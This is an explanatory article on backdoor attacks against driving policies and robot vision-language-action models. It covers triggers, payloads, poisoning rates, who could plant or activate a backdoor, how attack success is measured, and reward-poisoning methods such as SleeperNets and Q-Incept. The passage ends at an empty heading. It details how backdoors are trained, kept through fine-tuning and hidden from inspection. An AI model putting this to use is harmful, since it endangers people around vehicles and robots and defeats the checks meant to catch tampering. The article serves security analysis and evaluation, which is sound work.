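# Backdoor attacks on self-driving and robot models, and how simulation measures their harm

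## What a backdoor in a driving or robot model is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular input is present. Without that input, the model works normally and testers see nothing wrong. Security researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers, where they cause the model to mislabel a picture. Similar models now steer cars and move robot arms, so a backdoor can make a car brake on a motorway or a gripper let go. Whether this harms anyone depends on factors outside the model, such as the vehicle's speed, its other software and what is in its path.

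### How a learned policy acts

A policy is the software that maps a robot's or car's observations to its next action. In *BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in robot arms, an action is a list of seven numbers, of which three shift the hand, three rotate it and one sets the gripper. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes driving policies that take in a front-camera image, a navigation target and the car's speed, and return waypoints, the points the car should pass through over the next few moments. A conventional controller turns the waypoints into steering and acceleration. This repeats with each new image, about 20 times a second.

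In a modular driving stack, a perception module finds the lanes, signs and other road users, a prediction module estimates where those road users will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module follows it. Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. An end-to-end model replaces most of that chain with one network that turns camera images into waypoints or commands, so there are few intermediate outputs to check. A vision-language-action (VLA) model works the same way but also takes a written instruction as input, such as "put the bowl on the plate."

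How a backdoor affects behavior depends on whether the system is modular or end-to-end. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes how errors in perception pass to the layers that depend on it and grow there. But a separate planner may have access to evidence that contradicts the error, such as a map that already shows the stop sign. In an end-to-end model, the backdoor can act directly on the motion. Many working robots are somewhere between the two designs. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes hybrids in which a language model splits up the task and a separate policy moves the arm.

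Many of these policies learn by imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, which are recordings of what a competent driver or operator saw and did, and train the network to reproduce the action from the observation. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and training adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. An attacker can falsify the demonstrations used in imitation learning, and in reinforcement learning can also falsify rewards.

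### The hidden rule and its training objective

The trigger is the input that activates the backdoor, such as a sticker, an object on the table, a phrase in the instruction, a robot pose or another car's manoeuvre. The payload is the behaviour that follows. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples or demonstrations that the attacker has altered, and it varies widely between studies. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) alters 20% of the demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alters about 1%, which in its trials on a real arm meant 2 poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each task.

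Whatever the trigger, the attacker wants two things from training at once, and one formula holds both:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D_c}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x),\,a)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^\dagger)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x\oplus\delta),\,a^\dagger)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the action it should copy. The first term trains the policy to output the normal action $a$ on the clean data $D_c$. The second trains it to output the payload $a^\dagger$ on the poisoned data $D_t$, where the trigger $\delta$ is added to the observation $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Training can make both terms small at once because the network can use the trigger to distinguish the two cases.

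If an attacker can only add samples to someone else's dataset, ordinary training on the mixture still minimises this objective, with $\lambda$ equal to $\rho/(1-\rho)$ for a poisoning rate $\rho$. At a rate of 1%, the payload term has about a hundredth of the weight of the clean term, which helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found that clean examples tend to outweigh the poisoned ones. However, *TrapVLA* (2026) reports that increasing the share of backdoor data did not consistently make a plain backdoor easier to learn.

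Some attackers specify no payload. One objective in *BadVLA* only lowers the probability of the correct action when the trigger is in view, and the robot then takes an unspecified action, usually a useless one. A few attacks also use no poisoned data. Li and colleagues mention one that flips bits in a model's stored weights.

### BadNets and the stop sign

The idea entered deep learning in 2017, well before VLA models existed. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, then checks its accuracy on held-out images. A malicious trainer has to produce a network that passes this check but gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. The user fixes the network's architecture, so the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to encode the detector in the existing network's weights.

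Their driving example was a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 American road images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each placed on the sign and about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the poisoned detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. On clean images their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered detector, so the user would have noticed little or nothing when checking them. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

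That was one photograph, and no car acted on the label. The result showed that a network could contain such a rule and still pass a normal accuracy test, but not how often a vehicle would run the sign.

### Harm without a backdoor

An attacker can also leave the training alone and look for inputs that an untampered model happens to handle badly, which researchers call adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues compared them to bugs in a non-malicious model. To use one, an attacker has to search for a pattern that fools an existing model, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were solved, because giving special treatment to some property of the input is what neural networks are for.

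On the road, an attack on an unpoisoned model can look identical to a backdoor attack. Sun and colleagues' JackZebra system attacks unpoisoned driving models using a screen on the back of a car that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The attacker prepares images in advance, each tuned to push the driving model towards one of five steering angles, and software switches between them using a rear camera to track the victim's response. In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers tested two driving models on 39 pairs of an intended route and an attacker's route. With each model, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 pairs.

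The count does not establish how much of this the images caused. The study's comparison of driving style used a car deliberately sent along the attacker's route, so it is unclear how often the victim would have followed a lead car with a blank screen.

If someone had shown the same screen only to a poisoned model, they would have recorded 34 successes in 39 attempts, an attack success rate of 87%. They would naturally, but wrongly, have concluded that the backdoor worked very well.

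### The four-condition test

A tester can check for a backdoor by running a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. For example, a poisoned driving model might be supposed to swerve when it sees a roadside board with a certain logo. Each model drives the same stretch of road 100 times with the board and 100 times without it, and the tester counts the runs that end in a collision.

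- Clean model, no board: 4 collisions.
- Clean model, board present: 10. The board is distracting, or hides something.
- Poisoned model, no board: 6.
- Poisoned model, board present: 78.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials that count as successful attacks. If a collision counts as success, it is 78%. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does its proper task without the trigger: 94 runs in 100 free of collisions, against 96 for the clean model. For the harm that the backdoor adds, write $h$ for the collision rate and subtract twice:

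$$(h_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - h_{\text{poisoned}}) - (h_{\text{clean, trigger}} - h_{\text{clean}}) = (78 - 6) - (10 - 4) = 66$$

The first bracket removes the collisions that the poisoned model has even without the board. The second removes the board's effect on a model with no backdoor. The result is 66 percentage points, and with only 100 runs per condition, the 95% interval is roughly 54 to 78.

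Published ASRs rarely come from this calculation. *SilentDrift* (2026) defines ASR as the relative drop in the poisoned model's task success when the trigger is present, which would give 77% for the imaginary car. *BadVLA* uses all four conditions. It measures how far the poisoned model falls short of the clean model when the trigger is present, then scales that down by any performance the poisoned model loses without the trigger, which gives 74%. The same 400 runs have now produced four different figures, and a reader who sees only one can't tell how it was calculated.

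A stricter definition of a successful attack can change the success rate far more. Huang and colleagues distinguish making the robot fail its own task from making it complete the attacker's. When they re-ran one earlier attack on a set of simulated tasks, it made the arm fail its instruction in 94.2% of triggered runs but carry out the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

Three of the studies report enough figures to repeat the subtraction on real results. The table lists failures per 100 trials, where a failure is a misread sign for BadNets and an uncompleted task for the two robot studies.

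| Study and test | Clean model | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model | Poisoned model, trigger | Added by the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, signs given random wrong labels | 10.0 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 98.7 | 77.1 |
| *BadVLA*, picking up a drink can | 20.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, OpenVLA model, average of four task sets | 23.5 | 32.3 | 27.8 | 98.8 | 62.2 |

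In every row, the trigger raises the failure rate by 8 to 10 points even without a backdoor, because a yellow square covers part of a sign or an extra object on the table gets in the way. The last row needs some care because its first figure comes from other researchers' published evaluations, which may have used a different protocol. OpenVLA also fails about a quarter of its tasks to begin with, so no backdoor could add close to 100 points. A low figure in the last column may therefore reflect a mediocre robot as much as a weak attack.

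The second column matters most when the attacker has carefully designed the trigger. Huang and colleagues tune their trigger object's texture, size and position against the model before any poisoned training, which makes the object similar to a JackZebra image. In their simulated tests, the clean models never carried out the attacker's task with the trigger in view, so the redirection comes from the backdoor rather than from the trigger object alone.

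### A fifth condition: the near-trigger

A backdoor may also respond to things that resemble its trigger. The false activation rate is how often the payload occurs when the trigger is absent or only something similar is present. To measure it, the tester has to show the poisoned model some lookalikes. Suppose the imaginary car swerves in 8 of 100 runs past a board with the same colours but a different logo. Boards are common on roads, and if the car passes a hundred like this for each one the attacker puts up, most of the swerves will happen where no attacker intended any.

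Syeda and Elmahallawy designed a backdoor that should activate only when two triggers appear together, a robot pose and a faint pattern in the camera image, and trained the model to ignore either one alone. On a cube-sorting dataset, the model produced the payload 79% of the time with both triggers and 0% with only one. On a pick-and-place dataset, the rates were 43% with both and 46% with only one. The model responded to part of the trigger as readily as to the whole. Its score on clean inputs was still 100%, so a test without near-triggers would have missed the problem. For triggers made of words, the near-triggers are paraphrases, and *TrapVLA* includes a test with synonyms.

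### Why a wrong output is not yet an accident

Syeda and Elmahallawy scored their attacks on 100 recorded moments held back from training. In this kind of test, called open-loop, the tester compares the model's action with a reference, and the next recorded moment is the same whatever the model did. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it observes next. Huang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on a robot arm in simulation, with 500 clean and 500 triggered episodes for each setting.

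Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether the rule is in the model, but they cannot show what happens after a wrong output. At 50 km/h and 20 images a second, a car moves about 70 centimetres between images. If it misreads a stop sign in one image and reads it correctly in the next, the error has very little effect. Tracking software that follows objects over time may discard a single odd reading, and a separate emergency brake may use a different sensor. JackZebra, by Sun and colleagues, had to overcome this kind of recovery. It needed a stream of images instead of one because the victim kept trying to return to its planned route, and drove normally again when the screen went blank at a red light.

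A policy can recover only after it takes a new observation, though, and some policies do so less often. The policy that Syeda and Elmahallawy attacked predicts 50 actions from a single observation, so one triggered image can commit an arm to a long movement before any later image can affect it.

Liu and colleagues point out that a small corruption may also compound over repeated cycles of acting and observing, and that a series of individually safe steps can add up to an unsafe path. A car that steers slightly wrong then plans from a slightly different view of the road and steers wrong again. An open-loop score may therefore overstate the harm if the car would have recovered, or understate it if each output looks nearly right but the car still ends up in the wrong lane.

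## Who could plant a backdoor and who could activate it

In a backdoor attack, someone alters the model before it goes into service, and someone later presents the trigger. One person may do both, but the two acts need different kinds of access, and a study can be convincing about one and vague about the other.

Someone who can plant a backdoor may not be able to activate it. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack triggered by the position of a robot arm's six joints at the start of a task. The attacker plants the backdoor by altering some of the demonstrations used to train the arm. Activating it requires moving the joints, so Guo and colleagues assume the attacker is a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm. But many technicians couldn't alter the training demonstrations, and a stranger who uploads poisoned ones to a public website can't move the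 joints. A technician could also damage the arm without a backdoor, but the backdoor lets the damage happen later and look like an ordinary fault in the model.

### Supplying the data

In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues consider an attacker who compromises the data loggers on a carmaker's test vehicles and adds errors to the measurements, or who corrupts an outside supplier's files. The attack targets the conventional controller that keeps a car's distance and lane. Engineers tune this controller's few settings from such logs. The attacker must control the recorded measurements and commands, and work out beforehand how the errors will shift the settings. Burbano and colleagues point out that a change is easier to notice in this controller than in a neural network, because it has so few numbers to inspect.

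Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, assume the attacker is inside a company that labels driving data. They note that the firm Scale AI is credited with labelling two leading driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, and that a third, BDD100K, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

However, the attack by Chen and colleagues needs much more than labelling. The attacker must add driving recordings in which other cars perform the trigger manoeuvre, replace the victim car's action with the payload, and rewrite the reward. An annotator normally receives recorded scenes and returns labels, such as boxes around the vehicles. The steering commands come from the car's log, and the developer can calculate the reward separately. A dishonest annotator could poison a sign detector like the one in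 *BadNets* by mislabelling signs, if some of the images already showed the trigger. To carry out Chen and colleagues' attack, the same annotator would need permission to rewrite the finished dataset. The study therefore applies more to whoever assembles or hosts a dataset than to the people who label it. It makes milder assumptions about knowledge, since the attacker does not know the training algorithm and has no control over the training.

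Robotics groups also share demonstrations. Syeda and Elmahallawy took both their datasets from LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform run by the company Hugging Face. Someone who contributes demonstrations controls everything in them, including the images, instructions and actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an attack called GoBA that needs little beyond poisoned demonstrations, which pair an ordinary object with the attacker's goal. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters when the robot is running.

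What a contributor can't control is how much clean data everyone else provides. To reach a poisoning rate $\rho$ among $N$ clean demonstrations, the attacker has to add

$$m = \frac{\rho N}{1-\rho}$$

poisoned ones. With 200 clean demonstrations, a rate of 1% takes 2 and a rate of 20% takes 50. With 100,000 clean demonstrations, the same rates take about 1,000 and 25,000. A 20% rate, which Syeda and Elmahallawy use, is believable if the attacker supplies much of a small dataset for one task. It is hard to believe of a stranger adding files to a large shared collection.

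Lower poisoning rates are easier to achieve but less reliable. Syeda and Elmahallawy re-ran two earlier attacks at the 2% rate used in the original papers. With SilentDrift, the payload never appeared. With TabVLA, an attack that makes the gripper open, the payload appeared in 38% of triggered tests on one dataset and 73% on the other, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to 86% and 56%, respectively. Syeda and Elmahallawy counted both attacks as failures to plant a backdoor.

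Yet Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, had made TabVLA work at a poisoning rate of 4%. When the trigger was an object in the image, average success was between 74% and 97% on three models. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so the higher poisoning rate may explain only part of the difference. This matters to a real attacker, who uploads some data and may never learn which result they got.

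An attacker who knows more about the model can succeed with less poisoned data. Huang and colleagues, who poison only 1% of the demonstrations, tune their trigger object by measuring which parts of the image and instruction the model attends to. That requires access to the model's internals, which is realistic if the victim starts from a model that anyone can download. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and tests candidate triggers on a stand-in. Researchers call the first a white-box attack and the second a black-box attack. The terms describe only what the attacker knows about the model, so a black-box attacker may still have a great deal of control over the data.

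### Supplying the training or the finished model

*BadVLA*, like *BadNets*, assumes that a customer pays an outside service to train the model. The malicious service can add training samples and change the loss function and training procedure, but it cannot alter the network's architecture or influence how the customer deploys it. Unlike an attacker who only contributes data, the service can keep adjusting the backdoor until it works.

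A supplier of checkpoints, which are files of trained weights that others download, has at least as much control over the original training. But customers usually fine-tune a robot model by training it further on their own demonstrations, which the supplier can't see or change. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026). They poisoned OpenVLA, fine-tuned it on clean data and ran it on four sets of simulated tasks. After the fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 31.7% for BadVLA, 7.8% for a plain backdoor in the style of BadNets, and 95.3% for their own method, INFUSE. All three figures use BadVLA's formula, which measures lost task performance.

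In INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues trained a backdoor into the parts of a model that fine-tuning changes little and froze the rest. They found that fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions and read the robot's joint positions. *ATAAT* (2026) argues similarly that if a backdoor sits in individual weights that the model hardly uses, clean fine-tuning is unlikely to change them much.

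Although the comparison is somewhat unfair to BadVLA, which was designed for an attacker who does the last round of training, it shows that a high success rate measured right after poisoning may not last once customers fine-tune the checkpoint.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that INFUSE survives arbitrary fine-tuning, but their test was narrower. They found OpenVLA's stable parts by measuring how the model changed on the same four task sets that they later used to evaluate the attack. A real supplier would have to guess how customers will fine-tune the model, and a customer who retrained the image-processing part for an unusual camera might disturb the backdoor much more. The study's results on a second model, SpatialVLA, give some support to the broader claim, since the fine-tuning there used a different dataset and the average success rate was still 91.7%.

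A supplier might also provide only the simulator in which a robot trains. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who releases a simulator that tampers with the robot's observations and the effects of its actions. This attacker neither sees nor changes the rewards. They argue that earlier attacks on reinforcement learning assumed too much intrusion, such as access to the training machine's memory.

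An attacker could similarly poison a generator of artificial training data. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that one poisoned generator could produce many poisoned demonstrations, which would affect models that were not exposed to the original attack. The attacker would also have no difficulty reaching a high poisoning rate, because the victim would be producing the poisoned data.

### Examples in a prompt

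Some robots use a language model to plan or to write their control programs, and the model's prompt often includes a few worked examples. An attacker who can change those examples can plant a backdoor without access to the model's training. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that poisons the examples so that the model writes a faulty robot program when it receives a text trigger. The fault takes effect only when the robot sees a visual trigger.

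Other systems look up relevant examples in a database. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) includes an attacker who has limited access to such a database and can query the search tool without knowing how it works. These older studies concern language models that direct other software, so their results don't carry over directly to a VLA model that produces each movement itself.

### Who can produce the trigger

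Who could activate a backdoor depends on where the trigger has to appear. Syeda and Elmahallawy add a faint pattern to every camera frame, which is easy in an experiment, but on a real robot the attacker would have to get into the camera feed. Their pose trigger also requires altering the model's inputs. They feed it false joint positions at every step, wherever the arm actually is, and a technician couldn't reproduce this by setting the arm's starting position. Such a trigger will almost never occur by accident, but an attacker who can falsify a robot's sensor readings while it is running may not need a backdoor to make it misbehave.

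Anyone who can enter the room or stand by the road can place an object that triggers the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues use a blue mug, and *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* suggests a trash bin at the roadside. *TMT* (2026) shows GoBA on a real robot arm with an eggplant as the trigger. Common objects like these can also trigger the backdoor by accident. If a mug like the attacker's is in view during one task in 50, a group of robots that performs 1,000 tasks a day will encounter the trigger about 20 times a day. The owner might then notice the pattern and find the backdoor, so attackers also have a reason to choose a rare trigger.

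The specially tuned object that Huang and colleagues use should be rarer, but whoever activates the backdoor has to make it and put it in roughly the right place. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both argue that visual triggers are unreliable outside a simulator because lighting and viewpoint change how they look. Each group proposes a different kind of trigger, so each has some interest in arguing this, but the difficulty is real.

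Accidental activation is a bigger problem when the trigger is a reflection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, overlay a faint reflection of a person, bird or vehicle on a front-camera image. They chose reflections because they are common on real roads and don't look suspicious. A driver passing shop windows might therefore activate the backdoor repeatedly, while an attacker would struggle to produce the right reflection at the right moment. The study compares images with and without the artificial overlay but doesn't measure how the poisoned models respond to real reflections, so it doesn't establish whether the trigger is usable.

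To use a driving manoeuvre as the trigger, the attacker needs one or more cars and drivers who can keep to a pattern. Chen and colleagues use two cars that overtake the victim at the same time. They found that a model trained only on this trigger also reacted when a single car overtook, which happens constantly on a motorway. They therefore added similar manoeuvres to the training data, paired with the correct response. The speed pattern in *BADControl* needs only one car. How often ordinary stop-and-go traffic would reproduce that pattern depends on how closely the timing has to match.

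To activate a backdoor with a trigger phrase, someone must control the robot's instruction. This could be the robot's user, someone who sends text to it, or an intruder. In DropVLA, one of the attacks that *TMT* examines, the triggered instruction includes the word "carefully", which people also say to a robot that is holding a glass. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues instead use the word "magic" between asterisks, which hardly anyone would type by chance, and also require an object to be in view.

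Requiring two triggers together should make accidental activation much rarer. If a trigger object is present in one task in 20 and a trigger word appears independently in one instruction in 100, both occur in one task in 2,000. This works only if the model has learned to require both triggers, and in one of Syeda and Elmahallawy's tests it had not.

A robot's starting pose is usually stable, so an unusual one should seldom occur by accident. But Guo and colleagues search for the smallest change in pose that still activates the backdoor, because a person might notice a large one. A smaller change is more likely to occur by accident, through a worn joint or a slight calibration error.

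### What the payload does

The simplest payload is disruption, which only has to make the robot fail its task. In Guo and colleagues' attack, the arm may miss the target bin or drop the object on the way. Other attacks cause one chosen action. TabVLA makes the robot open its gripper, and Chen and colleagues' driving attack makes the car suddenly turn left. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also lists gradual drift from the correct path, which counts as disruption here if the attacker only wants the task to fail.

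A long task chosen by the attacker is harder to achieve because the robot has to complete a whole sequence of actions. In Li and colleagues' *AttackVLA*, for example, an arm told to put a blue cup on a plate is meant to put fried chicken in a rubbish bin instead. Attacks of this kind succeeded 58.4% of the time on average, while BadVLA's disruption averaged at least 98% on each of the same three models. Neither rate measures danger, since dropping a full kettle could injure someone, while moving fried chicken precisely to the wrong place probably wouldn't.

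A delay attack makes the model's answer late without changing its content. The reflection attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues trains models that answer questions about road scenes to begin with a long, irrelevant passage when triggered. The trained models did this in between 0% and about 46% of triggered cases, depending on the model, the reflection and the passage. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in each extra second, but the delay matters only if the car waits for the answer before braking or steering. The experiment used recorded images, so it did not test the effect on a moving car.

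The table matches each kind of access to one study. The first column lists what the attacker must control to plant the backdoor.

| Access needed to plant it | Trigger | Payload | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet logs: measurements and commands | Speed pattern of a nearby car | Disruption of cruise control | Burbano and colleagues |
| Outside annotation, with power to change actions and rewards | Two cars overtaking together | One chosen action: a sudden left turn | Chen and colleagues |
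| Driving dataset: images and written answers | Faint reflection | Delay | Liu and colleagues (reflection attack) |
| Robot dataset: images, instructions and actions | Object and phrase together | Chosen long task | Li and colleagues (*AttackVLA*) |
| Fine-tuning demonstrations | Arm's starting pose | Disruption | Guo and colleagues |
| Outsourced training | Object or image patch | Disruption | *BadVLA* |
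| Downloaded checkpoint: the whole original training | Blue mug | Chosen action, scored as disruption | Zhou and colleagues |
| Training simulator: observations and effects of actions | Pattern in the robot's observations | One chosen action, such as accelerating | Rathbun and colleagues |
| Examples in a language model's prompt | Text and something the robot sees | Chosen behaviour from a faulty program | *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* |

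Each success rate applies only to the kind of access listed in its row. For example, Zhou and colleagues reported 95.3% for an attacker who controlled the original training, and a stranger who contributes a few demonstrations should not expect the same rate.

### The field record

In all of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves. Their results show that someone with the stated access could do it, but they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with a public robot dataset or checkpoint, or with a vehicle or robot in service. Driving datasets credit outside labellers, and developers build on downloaded models, so opportunities to plant a backdoor exist, but these facts don't show how often anyone has used them.

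A software flaw in LeRobot, the platform from which Syeda and Elmahallawy took their data, is better documented. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the platform had nearly 24,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. LeRobot can run a policy on one computer, the policy server, and send its actions to a robot elsewhere. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, the software unpacked data from the network without checking who had sent it. The data format, pickle, can carry commands that run as the computer unpacks it, so an attacker who could reach either machine over the network could run their own code on it.

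GCVE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. It also includes a 24 April 2026 assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which lists the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept). This means that a demonstration of the attack existed, but not necessarily that anyone had used it against a working robot.

The flaw could help an attacker plant or activate a backdoor, though it is not itself a backdoor in a model. An intruder on the policy server could plant one by replacing the model's weights with poisoned ones, or activate one by inserting a digital trigger into the images the model receives. They could also send the robot harmful actions directly, which would be simpler.

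A security scanner can look for malicious commands hidden in a model file, but a backdoor consists of ordinary weights and contains no commands to find. An accident report may record that a car swerved without recording that a particular logo was in view, so an accident caused by a backdoor could be recorded as an ordinary driving error. To identify the backdoor, investigators would need the model's weights, the sensor recordings, some idea of the trigger and, ideally, a clean model for comparison.

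## What theory shows about poisoning a policy

An attacker with access to training still has to make the model learn the payload. This is simple in imitation learning, where the model copies the poisoned demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy will learn to brake when a certain logo appears only if braking appears to increase its reward. A few studies, most of them from one group at Northeastern University, prove that under certain assumptions an attacker can always create that appearance.

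### Return and value

A policy's return is the sum of all the rewards it receives from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function $V(s)$ is the policy's average return from the state $s$. An action that earns the reward $r$ and leads to the state $s'$ is therefore worth $r + \gamma V(s')$, and training pushes the policy towards the action with the largest total.

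### Paying a fixed bonus

The earliest method rewards the agent for taking the target action, the one the attacker wants the trigger to cause. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors this way in agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of the screen. When it appeared in training, the attacker replaced the game's reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents play badly with the patch in view and normally without it.

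A bonus of 1 is worth a lot in a game where one wrong move costs little. But suppose a car's normal action leads to a future worth 50 and the target action, a swerve, leads to one worth 20. The discount factor is 0.99 and neither action earns anything else immediately. With the trigger in view, the two actions are worth:

- Swerve: 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8
- Normal action: −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5

The car learns to ignore the trigger because swerving loses it 29.7 in future reward, and the bonus and penalty together offset only 2 of that. Each would have to be about 15 for swerving to yield more reward than not swerving.

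Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that no fixed bonus, however large, works for every task. They also show that a bonus can worsen the agent's ordinary behaviour, because the agent learns to value encountering the trigger. In their counterexample, the agent can reach its goal by a short route or by one that is a step longer, which gives it another chance to collect the bonus. If the bonus equals the reward for reaching the goal, the longer route becomes better once the poisoning rate exceeds $1-\gamma$, which is 1% when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

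Their experiments with a simulated racing car show both problems. With a bonus of 5, the TrojDRL method produced the target action only 18.1% of the time. With a bonus of 10, it did so 73.0% of the time, but the car's return without the trigger fell to about 27% of an unpoisoned car's. These are averages over three training runs whose results differed widely, so the exact figures are unreliable.

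### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets avoids the problem by making the altered reward depend on the future that the action leads to. When the trigger is in view, the agent receives

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent takes the target action $a^\dagger$ and 0 otherwise. Adding the discounted future $\gamma V(s')$ to get the action's total worth cancels the second term. In the example, the swerve earns 1 − 19.8 and leads to a future worth 19.8, for a total of 1. The normal action earns −49.5 and leads to a future worth 49.5, for a total of 0. The swerve now wins however bad its consequences are.

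With the trigger, the scene now has a value of at most 1, compared with 49.5 without it. This drop would distort the value of the agent's previous action, so the attacker adds the discounted difference, about 48 here, to the previous reward.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under these rewards, a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also prove that a policy is optimal in ordinary states if and only if it would have been optimal without the poisoning. An optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat from any state. The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur in the ordinary task and that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary observation. It also assumes that the attacker knows the value function exactly. In practice, the attacker waits until an episode ends and estimates the values from the rewards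 that followed. To do this, the attacker must have broken into the machine that runs the training.

In experiments, SleeperNets reached an average attack success rate of 100% on each of six tasks. The best evidence that the cancelling term matters comes from the racing car task, where, with a bonus of 10, the success rate was 22.3% without the term and 100% with it.

The study describes its poisoning rates as below 0.05%. That fits the limits it set for two Atari games (0.03%) and a bitcoin-trading task (0.005%), but the limit was 0.5% for the racing car, a small navigating robot and a driving task called Highway Merge. The attack stops poisoning while its success rate is 100%, so the actual poisoning rate can end up below the limit. On the game Breakout, it fell to 0.001%. On Highway Merge, the attack became less effective at lower poisoning rates. Its success rate was 100% at a poisoning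 rate of 0.5%, 95.1% at 0.25% and 1.1% at 0.1%. These three tests used a bonus of 40 and left out the cancelling term, so the full method might have done better at the lowest rate.

To measure the attack's success rate, Rathbun and colleagues generate a simulated episode without the trigger, add the trigger to every observation, and calculate how likely the agent is to choose the target action. This test is open-loop, meaning the simulator never carries out the actions chosen under the trigger, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean that any simulated car crashed.

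### Keeping rewards within the normal range

SleeperNets can require very large rewards. In the example, the attacker sets the reward to −49.5 on one step and adds 48 to the reward on the step before. If the task's ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1, a one-line check would catch this. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which would unintentionally disable the attack. With clipping, both triggered actions in the example would receive a reward of −1. The swerve would then be worth 18.8 and the normal action 48.5, so the car would drive normally.

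Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the altered rewards to stay within the range that the task itself produces. Their attack, Q-Incept, falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the example, the agent drove normally and reached a future worth 50, but in the altered record it saw the trigger, swerved and reached the same future. The swerve appears to be worth 1 + 49.5 = 50.5, and the normal action, with the lowest allowed reward, −1 + 49.5 = 48.5. A small bonus is now enough because the altered record pairs the swerve with the future that normal driving produced.

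Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two properties for an idealised version of this attack, in which the target action always has the consequences of the best available action. The real attack approximates this by using a separate network to estimate which actions were good. Most of its success comes from changing the stored actions. In a simulated task of defending a computer network, Q-Incept succeeded 93.2% of the time on average, but less than 5% of the time when the researchers left the stored actions unchanged.

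Highway Merge was the hardest of the seven tasks Rathbun and colleagues tested. The agent is supposed to move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road, and the attack tries to make it merge right instead. Even with 10% of the training steps poisoned, Q-Incept's success rate averaged 61.6% and varied widely between training runs, while SleeperNets and TrojDRL stayed below 2% under the same limits on reward. The researchers suggest three causes. The task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. The agent also learns the task quickly, and a crash ends the episode, so a badly timed merge to the right loses all later reward.

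The last cause matters for judging harm because it suggests that a payload is harder to plant where it does more damage. Breakout was the easiest task. Its payload was to do nothing, which a player can often do for several steps without losing anything. Q-Incept also reached 100% success on Frogger, where one wrong move can end the game, so the pattern isn't strict. Still, a high success rate on a task that tolerates mistakes is poor evidence that an attack would succeed on a dangerous one.

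### Planting a backdoor without touching rewards

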